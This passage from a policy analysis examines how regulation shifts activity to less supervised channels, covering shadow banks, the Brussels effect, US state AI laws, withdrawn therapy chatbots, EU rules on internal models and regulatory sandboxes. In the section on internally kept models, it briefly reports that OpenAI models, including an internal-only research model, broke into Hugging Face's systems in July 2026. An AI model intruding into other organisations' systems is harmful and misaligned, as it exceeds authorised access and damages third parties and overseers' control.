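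The best measurement of risk moving to less supervised firms comes from American mortgages. Between 2007 and 2015, shadow banks, which lend money but do not take deposits, nearly doubled their share of new home loans. They are subject to state regulation and consumer protection law but exempt from most of the rules meant to keep banks solvent. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examines how much of the growth came from tougher bank regulation and how much from online technology.

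They used the fact that new burdens on banks affected some parts of the country more than others. Four burdens increased after the financial crisis:

- Banks had to hold more capital.
- Rules became tougher on mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments.
- Banks faced lawsuits over past mortgage lending.
- A lenient federal supervisor closed, and its savings institutions came under a stricter one.

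Buchak and colleagues compared places where lenders were more and less exposed to each change. Banks lent less where the regulatory burden rose more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

Their model of the mortgage market attributes about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. An earlier draft put the shares at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. The small change between drafts is reassuring, but both sets of estimates depend on how well the model describes what banks would have done under the old rules. The local comparisons are stronger evidence that regulation moved some lending, but the 60% estimate does not come from them.

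This is displacement in the full sense, because a family could get much the same loan on the same house from a less supervised lender. But most of the burdens, such as numerical capital requirements, were strict and not especially unclear. The lawsuits come closest to uncertainty, because a bank could not know which of its old loans the government would challenge. The study does not show how much of the growth the lawsuits caused on their own.

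Online lenders depended almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Taxpayers could therefore still bear losses on loans made by firms that bank supervisors did not examine.

### Laws that follow the customer

Bank rules applied to one type of lender, so borrowers could get loans from another. Many technology laws instead apply to anyone who serves people in a certain place. The AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, and some whose systems run abroad if people in the EU use the output. An AI company that moved its headquarters from Paris to San Francisco would still be covered if it kept its French customers.

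Such a law can also change what companies do elsewhere through the Brussels effect, as the GDPR did with websites it did not cover. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor who named the effect in 2012, argues that companies adopt a strict standard everywhere, even where no other government requires it, when the market is large, the regulator can enforce strict rules, the rules target something that cannot easily move, such as consumers rather than capital, and it is costly to make different versions of a product for different places.

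In a 2022 GovAI report, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU too, to be especially likely among large US technology companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk. They argued that the effect depends on how early in development a company has to split its product into versions. Training two models on different data is expensive, so a company may build a single model that follows the EU's rule about training data and use it everywhere. If the EU instead requires a notice to users, the company can show it there and omit it elsewhere at little cost.

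American regulators can have a similar effect. In November 2026 California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they entered work zones, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), though it could have moved those cars to freeways in Texas or Arizona. It described the restriction as temporary (AFP, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*). Waymo uses the same software in every city, so the fault California found was present in its other markets too, and the company had its own reasons to avoid a freeway crash in another state.

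Companies can vary software by market more easily than Bradford assumes, which limits the Brussels effect. Apple can switch off a feature on European iPhones alone, and Meta used a license to bar European developers from its image-reading Llama models. Companies can also leave a market that is worth less to them than the cost of complying, as some American newspapers did when the GDPR took effect.

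A law that covers foreign companies also has little effect if regulators cannot collect fines. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, received fines of about €90 million from the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities between 2022 and 2024. It has no office in the EU, maintains that EU law does not apply to it, and has not paid. A company with European customers and bank accounts would find it much harder to refuse. Laws that apply based on where customers are therefore work better against large, visible developers than against small firms with no assets in the country.

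### Have AI developers avoided states with AI laws?

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. No leading developer appears to have left the state or withheld a model from Californians because of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

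Companies had predicted worse effects from an earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The governor vetoed it that September, so the predictions were never tested.

The laws that passed gave developers much less reason to leave than the strictest state proposals would have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and industry rules up to June 2026, finds that those proposals failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law. A company with political influence can get a rule changed instead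 of moving away, much as the German electricity companies said they could.

Moving would also have achieved little. SB 53 covers developers based on the computing power they use in training and their revenue, not where they are headquartered. To escape it with any confidence, a company would probably have to give up its California customers as well as its offices there. Eleven months is also a short time to observe relocations, so the record so far is weak evidence of how companies would react to a stricter law. Illinois may provide a better test because its new law, SB 315, requires third-party evaluation.

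State laws have affected smaller AI products more. Under the Illinois law on AI therapy, Ash's makers blocked users in the state and Earkick changed its description. Sony has refused to sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the state's biometric privacy law lets people sue over face recognition. Both laws are strict, and Ash's makers and Sony responded by leaving Illinois while staying in the rest of the country. Developers can also challenge a law in court, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in December 2025 when it sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

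### The federal campaign against state laws

Developers also have to guess whether state AI laws will survive. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by early December.

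An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply with the law until a court or Congress intervenes. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the order may hold back innovation by adding to regulatory uncertainty. This is plausible, but neither they nor CSIS measures any effect on AI companies.

Real-options theory suggests that the effect of regulatory uncertainty depends on the cost of compliance. A company that already has a safety framework can publish it cheaply and loses little if a court later strikes down the requirement. Hiring outside auditors or rebuilding a product for one state costs more, so a developer has more reason to delay that work while the dispute continues. But delaying is risky if the law is already in force, because the state can still impose penalties.

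Federal policy on the most capable models has been unpredictable too. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring government review before release, then settled on a voluntary system in June. On June 12 the government also issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using Fable or Mythos. A developer that had planned around the administration's deregulatory promises could not easily have foreseen this rule, which stopped the activity rather than moving it elsewhere.

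A federal law that overrides state laws would largely end the state-by-state differences that allowed Uber to move its cars. Its effect on scrutiny would depend on the standard Congress chose. If Congress adopted something close to SB 53, developers would face similar duties in every state. If it overrode state laws without replacing them, every state would become as lenient as Arizona was in 2016.

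## When a product is withheld, what do people use instead, and who oversees it?

When a company withdraws a product because the law is unclear, its customers must go without or switch to a substitute, which may get more or less outside scrutiny than the original. The best-documented case is Ash, the therapy chatbot that Slingshot AI pulled from the UK in January 2026.

### Why Ash left the UK

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, trained Ash on mental-health data and released it as a free app in July 2025, after 18 months of development and tests with 50,000 people. *Slingshot AI Launches Ash* (Pennic, 2025) called Ash "the first AI designed for therapy". The company was more cautious that November in slides for the FDA's advisers. It presented Ash as an app for "daily struggles" such as stress, said the app did not treat or diagnose disorders, and recommended that the FDA keep applying its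 general wellness policy.

That description offers makers less protection in Britain, where Aguilar reported that they have little room to avoid device law by claiming a wellness purpose. The MHRA does not appear to have commented publicly on Ash, but its guidance suggests it would have been concerned that Ash generates its own replies, which goes far beyond passing on information. Slingshot AI had also publicized a study in which users' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved, and the MHRA can treat such claims as evidence of a medical purpose.

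Slingshot AI's chief executive explained the withdrawal by telling users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours." Coder, whose Society for Digital Mental Health favors specialized tools over general chatbots, said the company had spent months talking with regulators before it withdrew.

The company's complaint is fairly weak if it meant that it could not tell whether Ash was a device, because the guidance strongly suggested that Ash was one. The complaint is more convincing if it was about what the maker of such a device would have to prove. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA conceded that devices built on large language models might struggle to meet the requirements, but did not exempt them.

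In theory, Slingshot AI could have stayed in Great Britain cheaply, because it could probably have self-certified Ash as a Class I device there. But selling the app through UK-wide stores would probably have also required an outside assessor, because of the EU rules in Northern Ireland. Certifying Ash as a treatment in Britain would also have made it harder to tell the FDA that the same app was only for wellness. Strict requirements and unclear ones probably both contributed to the withdrawal.

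The rules were also about to change. A government commission on AI in healthcare, hosted by the MHRA, was due to publish recommendations by the summer of 2026, according to its *Summary minutes*. It published them on September 10. Real-options theory would predict a pause while the rules were unsettled, but pausing a product already on sale also cuts off its users.

### Where Ash's users went

*Generic AI or Nothing*, a preprint, surveyed 393 UK adults who had used a specialized AI wellbeing app in the 90 days before it was withdrawn in January 2026. Its summary does not name the app, but Coder attributes the same results to Slingshot AI's survey of Ash users.

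Since losing the app, 27% of respondents (about 106 people) named general-purpose AI as their main source of mental-health support, 26% had no support, and 13% had professional care. The remaining third presumably relied on other sources, such as friends or other apps. In total, 157 people had used general-purpose AI for mental-health support, most often because of its instant availability (78%) or cost (74%). Of all respondents, 60% said their access to support had worsened.

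The survey is useful because it reached people who had lost a product, whereas most claims about substitution are guesses. But it had no comparison group, such as American users who still had Ash. Some of the 157 had probably already been using ChatGPT alongside Ash. The 157 make up 40% of the sample, close to the 37% of UK adults who reported such use in a 2025 poll by the charity Mental Health UK, cited by Medical Device Network. The poll asked about any past use and the survey about use since the withdrawal, but the similar percentages suggest that many former Ash users would have turned to a general chatbot anyway.

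Slingshot AI also had an interest in the survey's result. Its head of research, Caitlin Stamatis, describes the reality for many consumers as "ChatGPT – or nothing", which is almost the title of the preprint. When Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, the company asked users there to email their legislators. In its message, according to Fortune, the company called the law misguided and complained that it shut out Ash while the unregulated chatbots it was aimed at could still do harm. People who answer a survey about an app they have lost are also probably more attached to it than those who ignore the survey, which would raise the share who say they are worse off.

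According to the preprint, the withdrawal did not redirect users toward human-led care. But Slingshot AI had always said that Ash was meant for everyday difficulties, not as a replacement for professional help. If so, many of its users did not need a therapist, and the 26% without support may include people who were coping well enough.

The 27% who moved to products that the MHRA mostly does not regulate as devices matter most for displacement. But nobody outside Slingshot AI had approved Ash for British users either, so these people lost more in company safeguards than in outside scrutiny. They would have lost more scrutiny if Ash had been a certified device.

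### What Italians did without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT let researchers observe how users responded rather than ask them about it. The data protection authority announced its order on March 31, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until April 28. By then the company had added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and age checks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimate, using difference-in-differences, that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

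Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at tools for getting around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose Google searches and Tor use had followed Italy's before the ban. Both rose significantly in the real Italy after the ban. They conclude that users quickly found ways around the restriction, and that the effort of doing so explains the brief drop in output.

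Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italian programmers temporarily produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The 50% drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of what people lose without ChatGPT.

The evidence on circumvention is more relevant here, although VPN searches do not measure how many people used one. Italians who got around the block kept using the same product but appeared to be in another country, so the Italian order did not protect them. A popular product can therefore remain in use after a block, while the local authority is less able to see who is using it.

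The Italian case provides little evidence about the effect of unclear law, because OpenAI blocked access in response to a regulator's order. It does suggest that what people use instead depends on which product is withheld. ChatGPT had no close equivalent in April 2023, so people had reason to look for ways to regain access, whereas former Ash users could switch to ChatGPT.

### Two closures in the United States

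Woebot Health retired Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, on June 30, 2025, for reasons its founder explained in some detail. The company had launched the app in 2017 and raised $90 million in a single round in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That year the FDA gave the company's planned treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which offers promising devices more contact with the agency during development. Primary care clinics in Ohio had recommended the app to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety.

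*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that founder Alison Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. Those requirements were already a problem before Woebot Health tried to add generative AI. The company then faced a second problem, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on large language models. Woebot Health had run an exploratory randomized trial of a generative tool (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, *Safety and User Experience*), but it could not know whether the FDA would accept that kind of evidence.

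In Darcy's account, then, strict rules came first and unclear rules made things worse, which is consistent with the two compounding each other. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would avoid the FDA altogether. The company's next product may therefore get less scrutiny than the treatment it had been developing, in which case the firm itself would have moved to a less scrutinized use. Woebot's former users may also have switched to other products, but nobody appears to have surveyed them.

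Yara AI is a weaker example of regulation removing a product. Its founders, technology executive Joe Braidwood and clinical psychologist Richard Stott, closed their therapy chatbot in November 2025, when it had a few thousand users at most. In *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025), Braidwood said that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis reached out. The "final straw" was OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

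Law did play a part. Braidwood said the Illinois ban made it harder to raise money, because investors wanted proof that Yara would not end up liable. But the company had run out of money in July, before the governor signed the ban in August, and Braidwood had been reluctant to approach an interested investor while doubting that the product was safe.

The Illinois law also influenced Yara's design. Braidwood's team found no agreed line between wellness and clinical care, so it wrote its own definition, partly inspired by the law. It then gave the chatbot one mode for emotional support and another for moving people toward human help. When the founders closed Yara, they published this software and templates that add stricter safeguards to popular general chatbots, which they expected people to keep using for therapy.

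### Specialized tools face device law and general chatbots mostly do not

According to the MHRA's 2023 statement, a language model that its developer directs only toward general purposes, without medical claims, is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that a developer builds, adapts or directs toward a medical purpose probably is. Because the rules emphasize intended purpose, two people can have nearly the same conversation about depression with two chatbots while device law applies to only one of the chatbots.

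A small developer may also have to answer for a model it did not build. Yara ran on models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The MHRA says that the maker of a medical device needs to show how it controlled the quality of the software inside it, but the records may not exist, or the model's developer may have them. A start-up could have to reconstruct the history of a model that its developer sells to the public without those records.

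Many people already use general chatbots for personal support. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that in an Oxford survey of 2,000 UK adults, a quarter of regular language model users looked to the models for meaningful conversation.

There is a case for regulating apps more strictly when they make medical claims. Regulators cannot require clinical trials of everything that someone in distress might use, including search engines and notebooks. Medical claims also create a particular risk, because a person who believes an app treats depression may put off seeing a doctor. Removing the claim reduces that risk even if the app's conversations stay the same.

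This argument is weaker when a general chatbot's answers include a therapeutic claim. In Slingshot AI's slides, an unnamed general chatbot tells a user that it could act like a "therapist-style helper" and teach evidence-based techniques, though it adds that it is not licensed. Slingshot chose the example, so it does not show how often this happens.

The law also covers general AI companies more fully once they sell health products. Pye reported that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI withheld from the UK, would probably count as a medical device there. In the US, the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law center at Harvard, argues that OpenAI cannot avoid FDA regulation just by stating that the product does not diagnose. But OpenAI could withhold the health version from the UK and still offer the ordinary ChatGPT, which people use for many of the same questions.

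| What a person in distress uses | Outside check before launch | Who can require changes later | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified therapy device in EU Class IIa | Notified body | Device authorities | Yes |
| Wellness app such as Ash | None | Device authorities, if they reject the wellness label; consumer and data protection authorities; courts | Yes |
| General chatbot | None for mental-health use | Consumer and data protection authorities; courts; in the EU, the Commission | Yes |
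| Model on the user's own computer | None for mental-health use | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | No |

General chatbots face scrutiny after launch, mostly from courts. By mid-2026, a San Francisco court was handling about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms, and Pennsylvania had sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as psychiatrists, according to the law firm Steptoe. Such cases can force a company to change its product, and they give developers an incentive to improve safeguards even where no device rule applies, but they start after someone has been harmed.

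### Does withdrawal protect users?

A regulator can reasonably answer Slingshot AI that people are better off without an unproven therapy tool, whatever they use instead. In November 2025, experts advising the FDA considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression. RAPS reported that they hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, and that they also worried about an over-the-counter version.

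Slingshot AI's evidence for its therapy chatbot, Ash, is modest. In a study of about 300 users with New York University, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved, and the company said its safeguards worked every time. Outside experts quoted in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025) said that the study proved nothing and that the safety tests were less thorough than the company suggested. The study followed people using the app in ordinary life, with no randomized control group. People often start using such an app when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved without it.

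The study was also too small to detect rare harm. If researchers see no cases of a harm among 300 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. At a rate of 0.1%, a group of 300 would probably include no cases.

It is also unclear how attached people become to these products. Some participants imagined the sound of Ash's voice or pictured Ash sitting in an office. *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, from the industry newsletter The Hemingway Report, asks whether this resembles the way patients carry a human therapist's perspective with them, and what happens when the "therapist" is available at any hour. Such attachment could help users or make them dependent, and it would make a sudden withdrawal of the product more painful. The people surveyed in Britain reported distress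 at losing the service.

The evidence for specialized tools is better than the evidence for Ash alone. In the Dartmouth trial of Therabot, people who used the chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and sometimes stepped in, which a free app with thousands of users does not offer. The trial therefore supports supervised use more than leaving Ash on the market.

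The evidence against general chatbots consists mainly of individual tragedies and large counts of users in distress. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused the product. The lawsuits and the count of a million people a week who express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT don't show how often it makes someone worse, because many of those people were already unwell and some may have been helped. Specialized apps have fewer reports of harm, but also far fewer users.

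A fair comparison would randomly assign similar people to a specialized chatbot, a general one or neither, and follow enough of them to detect serious harm. Without such a trial, it is unclear whether the British withdrawal was protective or harmful overall. It probably helped some of the 13% who now rely on professional care, if they would otherwise have stayed with the app. It may have hurt people who moved to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. The argument for withdrawal is strongest for people with serious illness, who were outside Ash's stated purpose, and weakest for people who used it to talk through an argument with a partner.

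### Models that nobody can withdraw

Some substitutes have no provider that a regulator could order to act. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control over a model's weights once it publishes them. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy, remove its safeguards and use it as a therapist, and the developer can't fix that copy or see the conversations. Authorities can still act against websites that host the model and businesses that build products on it. At present, few people who lose an app like Ash are likely to set up their own model, because ChatGPT is free and quick to open. Downloadable models would matter more if authorities also restricted general chatbots, because users and small app makers would then have a reason to switch to models that no company supervises.

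### Powerful models that companies keep for themselves

A company can also withhold a model from all customers and use it internally. Its staff may give the model difficult work and access to important systems. The risk then moves from the public to the company's own operations, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

An unreleased model can harm people who have never been its customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which gave the public an unusual view of how AI companies use models internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) recounts OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš also notes that AI companies describe their systems as heavily involved in developing new AI. That work takes place largely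 inside the companies, and it raises the possibility that AI systems will eventually build their successors without human help.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers such models. The Act applies when a provider puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues that this could cover internal systems. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an unreleased assistant at work, for example, OpenAI would arguably have put it into service in the EU.

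The duties for general-purpose models instead apply when a provider places a model "on the market", which normally means supplying it to others. But according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines also count a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that handles European customers' complaints would probably meet this test. It is much less clear whether a model that helps researchers in San Francisco write training code is "essential" to the chatbot their company eventually sells in Europe.

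The Act also has two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research interprets this as the period before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would cover training a model but not relying on it for daily work. The other covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company could argue that a model used only to improve AI qualifies, but a regulator could reply that the purpose is commercial. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the memorandum behind Apollo Research's analysis, treats this exemption as particularly complex.

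Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume that what they keep in-house falls outside the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Whether the Act applies to a model could therefore depend on the incident.

California's SB 53 is clearer on this point. Its duties on catastrophic risk extend to a company's internal use of its models, including those it hasn't released, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments. However, the law relies on companies to assess their own models.

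### Why keep a model inside?

Unclear law is probably a minor reason why companies withhold models from everyone. A company worried about European rules can launch in the US and delay the European release, as Meta and Apple did. Withholding a model everywhere requires a reason that applies everywhere, and companies have had several that do not depend on unclear law.

Fear of misuse is the oldest reason for withholding an AI product. In 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. Anthropic limited its release of Mythos because it also feared misuse.

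Companies also withhold models because of quality and cost. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 and used it to train the smaller Llama 4 models. It released those models but not Behemoth. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release. A large model can be worth running for a few hundred researchers, or for training a cheaper model, even if serving it to millions of customers would lose money. Every model also spends some time inside the company before release, if only for testing.

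The US export control directive of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already released, and a developer that expects more such orders has a reason to launch later or to fewer people. But companies rarely explain why they have not released a particular model, and an announcement that cites safety may also advertise the model's capabilities. Nobody has published a count of unreleased models and the reasons for withholding them, as GovAI did for delayed releases in Europe.

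The gap in coverage could still matter more than the uncertainty. Selling a general-purpose model in the EU clearly brings duties, while using it internally may not, so even a company that understands the rules perfectly may avoid some duties by keeping the model in-house. That benefit is small compared with the revenue from a successful launch, but it matters more for a model that the company would rather use to get ahead of its competitors than sell to them.

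## Do sandboxes bring uncertain products under supervision?

A company that rewords its website, withdraws an app or keeps a model in-house has usually decided for itself what the law allows. A regulatory sandbox lets it ask the regulator first, by testing the product on real customers under supervision. If sandboxes work as intended, they should bring legally doubtful products under supervision that those products would otherwise escape. British finance has the longest record of using sandboxes, and regulators are now trying them with medical AI.

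### From application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced its sandbox in November 2015 and admitted the first firms a year later. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, describe how it works. A firm applies for one of two six-month test periods a year. The FCA selects firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit UK consumers, need the regulator's help, and have a test plan and safeguards for customers. During the test, the firm serves a limited number of people under a restricted authorization and reports regularly, while a case officer helps it with the rules. At the end it submits a final report and can then apply for full authorization, change its business, or agree with the FCA that it doesn't need authorization.

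Until the sandbox opened, a start-up needed every applicable authorization before it could serve its first customer, and it had to say exactly how its product would work while still designing it. The FCA says it relaxes the paperwork but not the standards. A firm with 50 customers has to protect them as well as a firm with 5,000 does, but it can use simpler arrangements. The FCA cannot waive financial legislation or the rules of tax and privacy authorities.

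*Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft dissertation chapter, draws on FCA documents, a questionnaire and interviews with 21 fintech firms, 15 of which had been in the sandbox. More than half of the interviewed firms said they used the tests mainly to learn whether their product could be legal, rather than whether the technology worked. In the questionnaire, a third of the 32 respondents said they had wanted to join to make sure they complied with the law, twice as many as wanted a cheaper or faster authorization. In real-options terms, the test gives a firm information it would otherwise have to wait for.

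FCA staff rarely gave firms definite answers, however. They offered hints, and the firms worked out how the rules might apply and wrote the test plans and risk registers. This reduces uncertainty but also gives a firm a large say in the standard it will have to meet. The chapter warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests over the public's.

Several firms came to the sandbox with a complicated product, learned that it would trigger heavy requirements, and redesigned it so that simpler ones applied. One firm had described its product wrongly in its application and thought the FCA would have refused to deal with it under that description. These changes resemble relabeling, except that the regulator knew about them and could object.

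### What admission is worth to a firm

Cornelli and colleagues tested whether the FCA's sandbox helps firms raise money. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. They left out firms that belonged to large companies and those with missing data, and followed 56 start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019.

Because the FCA admitted firms in stages, a firm that entered in June 2017 can be compared with firms that the FCA also selected but did not admit until 2018 or 2019. The groups did not differ systematically in age, and firms that entered earlier were not raising more money before they entered.

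After admission, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter, an estimated $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about 50%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered the sandbox, gave almost the same results. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that admission significantly increased firms' survival and patenting.

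The 15% and 50% estimates are hard to reconcile. If a firm becomes 50% more likely to raise money and its deals stay the same size, the average amount it raises should rise by 50%. The 15% comes from a formula that adds one to every amount before taking logarithms, because firms raised nothing in most quarters. Its result depends on whether amounts are measured in dollars or in millions. Cornelli and colleagues also found increases using methods designed for data with many zeros, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

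Admission could attract investors by lowering a firm's regulatory costs and uncertainty, or by signaling that the FCA had looked at the firm and found it credible. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. Firms less than five years old, which investors usually know least about, gained most. The number of first-time investors rose, as did the share from the US. The gains were strongest in the first two quarters, so many investors put in money before the six-month test had produced any results.

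Firms gained less from the sandbox if their chief executive had a background in law or finance. This is evidence that the sandbox lowered regulatory costs, since such executives would need the case officer's advice less. But investors may also have already trusted them to handle the rules, so the FCA's approval would have added little as a signal. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the extra funding came from clearer rules.

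### Effects on other firms

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five groups and concluded instead that the FCA mainly picks out stronger firms. They matched sandbox firms with other high-growth start-ups from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms had about twice as many employees and were more likely to raise money, but they did not grow significantly faster or raise significantly more after admission than before it.

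The two studies disagree less than they appear to. When Hellmann and colleagues compared only sandbox firms with each other, as Cornelli and colleagues had, they estimated that admission increased a firm's chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points per quarter. The margin of error was about seven points either way, so the estimate is consistent with the 3.1-point increase that Cornelli and colleagues found. The two teams also controlled for firms' characteristics differently.

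Hellmann and colleagues found more evidence that the sandbox helps firms outside it. For each additional firm that the FCA admitted from an industry, that industry had roughly 10% more new high-growth start-ups two quarters later and about 4% more other firms raising money after a year. There was no such increase in the quarters before admission, which makes it less likely that the FCA was choosing industries that were already booming. But the researchers looked at nine points in time for each outcome and found few clear effects, so chance may explain some of the pattern.

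They suggest that competitors copy solutions the regulator has accepted. For example, a crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy small stakes in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. If so, clarifying the rules for one firm also clarifies them for others, without giving the others special treatment. However, sandbox firms don't have to explain publicly why a test failed, and several interviewed firms wanted the FCA to set up a network for sharing such lessons.

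### Would these firms have escaped supervision otherwise?

Neither study followed firms that might have gone abroad or operated without authorization. In the interviews, firms in areas without clear rules said they had been unwilling to test a product until they were confident it could be legal, which suggests that they would have waited without the sandbox. The sandbox was useful because it brought their delayed products under supervision, but it did not bring back activity that had moved out of the regulator's sight.

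The firms that worry regulators most may never apply to a sandbox. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025), a critical review by an American law professor, points out that a sandbox teaches regulators nothing about companies that insist the law doesn't cover them. Uber took that position in San Francisco, and so does a chatbot maker that labels its product as wellness. Some interviewed firms said the FCA had rejected them because they could not yet explain the legal questions their product raised or afford a lawyer to do so, though they may have been the firms that most needed the advice.

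Allen also objects that funding and patent figures show benefits to firms but not to the public. Cornelli and colleagues agree that their results do not settle whether sandboxes make people better off, and did not try to measure effects on consumers. A risky lender, for example, could raise a lot of money, file patents and survive for years.

The best evidence on consumer harm is from Canada, where provincial regulators used sandboxes to supervise cryptocurrency trading platforms. Allen cites the law professor Doug Sarro, who found that the regulators kept these firms on special terms long after they had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from ordinary securities trading or had already caused serious harm to customers that drew public attention. They supervised the platforms but did not anticipate the new dangers that a sandbox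 is supposed to reveal. Sarro's work does not show whether customers would have been safer if the regulators had applied the ordinary rules or banned the platforms.

### Sandboxes as a way to attract firms

The FCA hoped that its sandbox would bring entrepreneurs and investment to Britain, and more than 50 countries have since opened their own. The UK's share of worldwide fintech funding rose from under 15% in 2010–2014 to over 20% in 2015–2019. But the first sandbox test began only in late 2016, and London had many other attractions.

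If sandboxes draw firms across borders, countries that opened one should gain funding relative to countries that didn't. In the master's thesis *Shopping for Convenience?*, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) tested this in European countries from 2013 to 2021 and found no significant effect. But a country's total funding is too crude a measure to show whether a few small firms moved. Allen expects the attraction to weaken as more countries open sandboxes.

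Attempts to run a single test across several countries have mostly failed. An international network of financial regulators invited applications for such tests in October 2020, and firms had to meet the entry conditions of every country where they wanted to operate. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run another round. A firm that wants to use sandboxes in several markets therefore usually has to deal with each regulator separately.

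Sandboxes offer firms both clearer and lighter rules, and countries may compete on either. A 2019 report for the United Nations, which Allen cites, found that regulators could resolve most questions from sandbox tests without live testing, often more cheaply through an advice office. Advice alone might therefore give firms much of the certainty they want without relaxing any consumer protection. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources their sandbox would need.

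### The AI Airlock and products that change purpose

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's sandbox for medical AI. In February 2026 it brought together regulators, clinicians, researchers, patient representatives and companies for a workshop on how a product's purpose can expand after launch. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the findings and stresses that they are not the agency's policy.

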